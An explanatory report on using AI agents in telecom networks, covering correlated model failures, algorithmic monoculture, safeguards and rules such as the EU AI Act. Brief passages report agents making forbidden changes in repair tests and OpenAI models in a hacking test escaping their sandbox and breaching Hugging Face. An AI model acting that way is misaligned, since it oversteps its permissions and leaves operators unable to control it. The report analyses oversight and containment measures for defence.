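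The chance figures are based on the assumption that every wrong answer is equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written exam. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how the questions are written. But if two agents misread the same confusing alarm, the reason hardly matters to an operator.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

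CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81 percent. Both would be wrong on 1 percent and pick the same wrong option a third of that time, so chance agreement is 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent of the questions, CAPA is about 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

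Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. If a network operator uses one model to check another's network changes, the checker may therefore approve a mistake it would have made itself.

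Both studies compared models in pairs, but a country with several operators also needs to know how often all the models fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, about two and a half times the rate expected from their pairwise similarity. This rate is uncertain because it amounts to only 17 problems.

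Chen's results also allow a rough estimate of *β* in the common-cause formula. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models was wrong 7.7 percent of the time, and all 15 were wrong 3.3 percent of the time. So when the best model was wrong, the other 14 were all wrong too about 43 percent of the time. On a harder set, that figure was 20 percent. With *p* = 0.001, these values would put the chance of a joint failure between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,300, however many models an operator used.

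Exam questions are a poor substitute for network faults, and a few errors in the answer key could make every model appear wrong at once. In Incident-Arena's repair tests, agents built on different models tended to fail in different ways, which gives some reason to expect less overlap in their failures. But agents in the same network may all read the same faulty alarm or outdated manual, which could make them fail together even if their models had little in common.

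### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organizations rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can be harmful even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Both firms can rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better candidates if neither did.

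A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 70 percent of the time, and each recruiter does so 50 percent of the time. The rest of the time, they rank the best candidate last.

- **Both use the algorithm:** one of them hires the best candidate 70 percent of the time. If the first firm misses that candidate, the second will too, because it has the same ranking.
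- **Both use their own recruiters:** one of them hires the best candidate 75 percent of the time, because the second recruiter may notice someone the first one missed.

Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. If the other firm uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the best candidate from 37.5 to 52.5 percent. If the other firm uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 32.5 to 35 percent. So both switch, and each ends up with a 35 percent chance instead of 37.5.

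In this example the loss is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how large it can be in a similar hiring market, concluding that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Telecom operators are in a different position because losing two networks at once can be far worse than losing them at different times. During the Optus outage, for example, phones could make emergency calls through other operators' towers, which would have been impossible if a shared model had disabled those networks too.

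The hiring model fits network diagnosis better. Two operators may be searching for the cause of a fault that affects both. If they use independent agents that are each right half the time, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one agent finds the cause. If they instead share a model that is right 70 percent of the time, both get the same answer, so the chance stays at 70 percent.

### The case for concentration

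The best argument for relying on one supplier is that its model may be better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best one. An operator that added weaker models for diversity could therefore make more mistakes.

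A single supplier can also repair a fault for all its customers at once. Without a shared supplier, engineers at 20 operators would have to find and fix similar problems separately. The advantage is greatest when the fault is easy to reverse. In June 2025, for example, Google switched off its faulty quota check worldwide within 40 minutes.

Using fewer suppliers also means fewer connections between different products. Agents from five suppliers have ten possible pairings, and engineers may need to test each one. The agents may also define terms such as "busy" differently. Verizon has called for common standards for AI agents, according to IEEE ComSoc. Such standards would reduce this advantage of using a single supplier and make it easier to switch suppliers.

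These benefits go mostly to the individual operator, while other people suffer much of the harm from a joint failure. Suppose a country has two operators. The best model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a major outage, and the second-best has a 2 percent chance. If both operators use the best model and a defect always affects both, the country has a 1 percent chance each year of losing both networks.

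If one operator switches to the second-best model and the failures are independent, the chance of both operators having an outage in the same year falls to 0.02 percent. If the second model shares 40 percent of the best one's failures, the chance is about 0.4 percent, less than half the original risk. But switching doubles that operator's own chance of an outage, so it has little reason to switch unless a regulator or a large customer gives it one.

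## Safeguards and rules for automated control of networks

An operator has little influence over which AI models its rivals use, but it can limit what its own automation does. Most of the safeguards are older than AI agents and work whether a person, a script or an agent changes the network. But agents act fast enough to weaken several of them.

### Staged rollout and limits on the rate of change

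Staged rollout takes time, and it fails when the first stage does not expose the fault. At Google, the faulty code was not used during the rollout, and at Microsoft, the bug appeared only under heavy load.

Joe Vaccaro, an executive at Cisco, argues in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) that AI agents leave too little time for stages. In Vaccaro's invented example, a database slows down at 2:17 a.m. One agent doubles its capacity, a second takes the addition for waste and starts merging databases, and a third sends more traffic through them. By 2:19 the database is down. (Cisco sells network monitoring, the kind of remedy Vaccaro recommends.)

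The argument holds for an agent's individual actions but not for installing the agent itself. Even if the agent acts very fast, an operator can run a new version in one region for a week before installing it elsewhere.

A limit on how much one program may change per hour is more useful for individual actions. The damage is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the time engineers need to notice a problem. If a program can change 1,000 cells an hour and engineers notice after 30 minutes, 500 cells will have the wrong setting. A limit of 40 an hour reduces that to 20.

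The same limit can prevent a good response to an emergency. T-Mobile's software made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during one storm, which would take a month under a limit of 40 an hour. Engineers could raise the limit during a storm, but a mistake would then spread faster too.

A limit on the number of changes also treats all changes alike, even though Rogers lost its network through the deletion of one filter. A better limit would be based on how many customers depend on the equipment, so that any change to a core router would exceed it and need special permission. The operator also needs a limit on the combined changes of all agents, because 20 agents that each change 40 cells an hour can together change 800.

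### Narrow permissions

TM Forum's *The AI did not “go rogue”* recommends basing an agent's permissions on the effect of its actions and how easily engineers can reverse them. An operator might let an agent restart a minor application by itself but only recommend a change to national routing.

An AI system that only diagnoses faults may not need access to the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, advises operators to send data out to such a system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network. It also advises them to log an AI system's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an engineer's.

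Telling an agent not to make a change is less reliable than denying it the access to do so, since agents in the Incident-Arena repair tests sometimes made forbidden changes. But narrow permissions slow repairs, because an agent that finds the right fix may have to wait for someone with wider access.

Permissions are also only as reliable as the software that enforces them. TM Forum describes a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the company's research environment, gained wider permissions and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information to help them pass the test. The test was far from normal network operations, because OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks and switched off some safeguards, but a network agent that met an obstacle could still look for a way around it.

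### Automatic reversal

With automatic reversal, software saves the old setting, applies the new one and watches the results for a set time. If they get worse, it restores the old setting. This is fast and uses few resources, but it cannot bring back a deleted database, and it misses faults that appear after the watching period ends. In a metastable failure, the overload can continue even after the software restores the old setting.

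Reversal can also bring agents into conflict. Vaccaro points out that an agent cannot reliably tell whether another agent's change was a mistake or a deliberate choice, so it may undo a repair. Recording a reason and an owner for each change would help agents tell the difference.

Cleaning up after a blocked change can cause an outage. Vaccaro describes a 2025 failure of Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers web traffic. An automated check correctly blocked faulty data, but removing the data triggered a dormant bug in another component. Operators therefore need to test the process for reversing changes as carefully as they test the changes.

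### Mathematical checks and simulated copies

A mathematical check can cover every case without testing each one. For example, 1,000 filter rules that each cover one continuous range divide the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses into at most 2,001 groups, and the filter treats all the addresses in a group alike. Testing one address from each group is therefore enough to prove that the filter never lets through a route it should block.

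The proof applies only to what the model includes. At Rogers, the core failed because of the number of routes, not the routes themselves, so a model that covered paths but not memory would not have shown the danger.

A simulated copy of the network, often called a digital twin, can include memory and load, but it covers only the situations that engineers or software try. Ericsson proposes that agents state the result they expect from each action, so that other software can check both in the copy before the action is taken. CISA advises operators to begin with simple simulations, which are quick to repeat, and then move on to realistic equipment before testing in production.

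The main difficulty is keeping the copy of the network accurate. Microsoft's load tests missed its bug because the test servers differed from the real ones. An operator also cannot copy its rivals' networks, so a simulation may not show how the operator's agents would interact with those of its rivals.

### Random delays

Random delays keep programs from acting at the same moment. Google's Service Control lacked a retry method that used them. Such delays can also limit how many devices apply a faulty rule before it is caught. Suppose 1,000 base stations receive the same wrong energy-saving rule, and each waits a random time of up to an hour before applying it. If engineers cancel the rule after six minutes, only about 100 stations will have applied it.

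The drawback is that a good rule takes half an hour to arrive on average, which is far too long for equipment that must clear a short circuit. Delays also do not add capacity, so a cloud region with room for 200 companies will still fill up if 500 move there one at a time. Identical programs must also start their random number generators from different values, or they will all draw the same numbers.

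### Practiced manual operation

CISA and its partners warn that engineers who rarely run equipment by hand may lose the skill. They advise operators to keep a way to return to manual control or conventional automation, and to decide in advance how poorly an AI system must perform before they switch back.

Engineers may also face far more work than they are used to when the software fails. TM Forum's level 4 target is for software to handle 90 percent of the listed fault situations. If faults are spread evenly across those situations, engineers will have ten times as many to handle without it. Staffing for that every night would cancel much of the savings from automation, so operators need to practice deciding which faults can wait.

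Some control loops, such as one that adjusts a cell ten times a second, are too fast for people to take over, so their fallback has to be a fixed setting or a simple script. Drills also have to be realistic, or they will miss weaknesses, as Rogers's drills did.

### The dispute over human approval

Human approval is the main limit that operators now place on AI agents. Deutsche Telekom's and Nokia's agents both need it for critical actions.

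TM Forum argues that human approval cannot be the only control, because nobody can meaningfully supervise thousands of decisions at machine speed. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, the checking takes 83 hours a day, enough work for ten engineers. Two engineers would have only about a minute for each change. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, they may also get used to seeing good ones and start approving them without looking closely.

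Requiring an engineer's approval also slows repairs. If an overload doubles every five minutes, it grows eightfold during a 15-minute wait. Ericsson estimates that agents could resolve up to 70 percent of routine network incidents automatically, though this is a supplier's estimate of their potential.

CISA and its partners are more cautious, advising operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because engineers know the context and regular involvement keeps them trained for an emergency. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. The DBA-Bench results support some caution, since human specialists repaired database faults far more safely than the best automated method. But those specialists made the repairs themselves, which is a different task from approving someone else's repair in one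 minute.

TM Forum proposes that people set the policy, review exceptions and keep the ability to intervene, while relying on software to contain agents that behave abnormally. Its main example, the Hugging Face breach, is evidence both for and against automatic containment. No engineer could have approved the more than 17,000 recorded events one by one, and Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI. But OpenAI's automatic barriers had already failed to contain the models.

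Human approval is most valuable for changes that are rare, far-reaching and hard to reverse. One engineer could properly check ten such changes in less than an hour a day. Smaller changes need automatic limits, because a person who sees them one at a time is unlikely to notice two agents reversing each other's changes.

### Gartner's forecast

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) forecasts that a badly configured AI system will shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its announcement includes no data or probability, and the forecast rests on its analysts' judgment. They argue that even developers cannot always predict how a small change in settings will affect a complex model. In their example, a faulty model controlling a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions.

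Gartner's forecast of a shutdown caused by AI could come true, and many of the documented outages began with an ordinary mistake in a setting. But those outages involved conventional software, so they provide little evidence of how soon AI will cause one. The forecast will also be hard to judge, because Gartner does not specify how long or widespread a shutdown would have to be.

Gartner, which sells advice to the security executives it is addressing, recommends a "kill switch" that only authorized operators can use. Such a switch is useful only if the network can run without the AI.

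### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including some used in critical infrastructure. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as radio equipment, the date is now August 2, 2028.

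Most AI that runs telecom networks may escape these duties anyway. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the law narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions that a system must meet:

- It is a safety component, which means that it directly protects people or property from physical harm.
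- It helps to run certain infrastructure, such as public telecom networks, cloud services or the electricity supply.
- The organization using it is one that a member state has designated as critical.

The draft gives AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as its example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure. It does not class AI that optimizes a network or predicts its load as high-risk, so load balancers and agents such as RAN Guardian would probably be excluded. The draft is stricter about electricity, where AI that looks for anomalies while monitoring a grid's stability counts as high-risk.

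The Omnibus may have widened the category of safety components. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimization, but still includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that could cut off emergency calls might qualify. The Commission published its draft in May, before the Omnibus became law, and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

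Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so adding human approval does not change its classification. High-risk systems must have human oversight, among other requirements. The supplier of an AI model used in such a system must also agree in writing to provide the information and technical access needed for compliance.

Systems in service before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent whose supplier updates the model every few months could lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

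### Guidance and outage rules elsewhere

CISA published its guidance on December 3, 2025, with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and covers operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as dams and generators. Telecom operators would have to adapt it for routers.

Much of the guidance concerns suppliers. It advises operators to ask where a product's AI models are hosted, reserve the right to switch AI features off, and require suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The guidance lists cascading failure among the risks, because AI can tie a system's actions more closely together, but its remedies are for individual operators.

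Outage rules can help regardless of which software has failed. Examples include the emergency roaming agreement among Canada's main operators after the Rogers outage, and Australia's tighter legal duties and recommendation on remote access to management tools after the Optus outage.

In the United States, most carriers must report cellular outages lasting 30 minutes or longer, and carriers must coordinate with one another during large disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*. Since 2024, the US telecom regulator, the FCC, has also required phone and cable companies to report on their networks during disasters. In June 2026, it adopted reliability rules for the newer internet-based 911 networks, but its announcement (FCC, 2026) does not mention AI. No federal rule appears to deal specifically with the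 use of AI to control telecom networks.

### Failures across several operators

Most of these measures deal with one operator's systems. Those that involve several operators mainly help after a failure has begun:

| Measure | What it covers | Help with joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI safety components | Little, since it assesses each system separately |
| CISA guidance | One operator's AI and its suppliers | Names cascading failure as a risk |
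| Australian recommendation | Access to an operator's own equipment | Speeds up each operator's repair |
| US outage reports | Individual outages | May reveal a shared cause afterwards |
| US disaster coordination | Cooperation between carriers | Helps with recovery |
| Canadian agreement | Emergency service on rival networks | Works only if a rival's network is still running |

Under the EU draft, assessors deciding whether an AI system is a safety component should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This test could lead them to overlook a common-mode fault, because a backup that uses the same AI model could fail along with the main system.

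The electricity sector has gone further. NERC has advised grid companies to collect the settings of data centers' backup systems. A telecom regulator could similarly ask each operator which AI models its agents use, what share of network changes depends on each model, and when each model is due for an update.

Such a record would also help investigators. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) considered whether a coordinated attack, faster software changes or a long-overlooked weakness caused the failures of November 2026. Knowing which suppliers the organizations shared would make it easier to test for a common cause.

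If a regulator found that two national operators depended on the same model, it could ask them to install updates a week apart. A fault that appeared within that week would then reach only one of them, and neither would have to switch to a weaker model.
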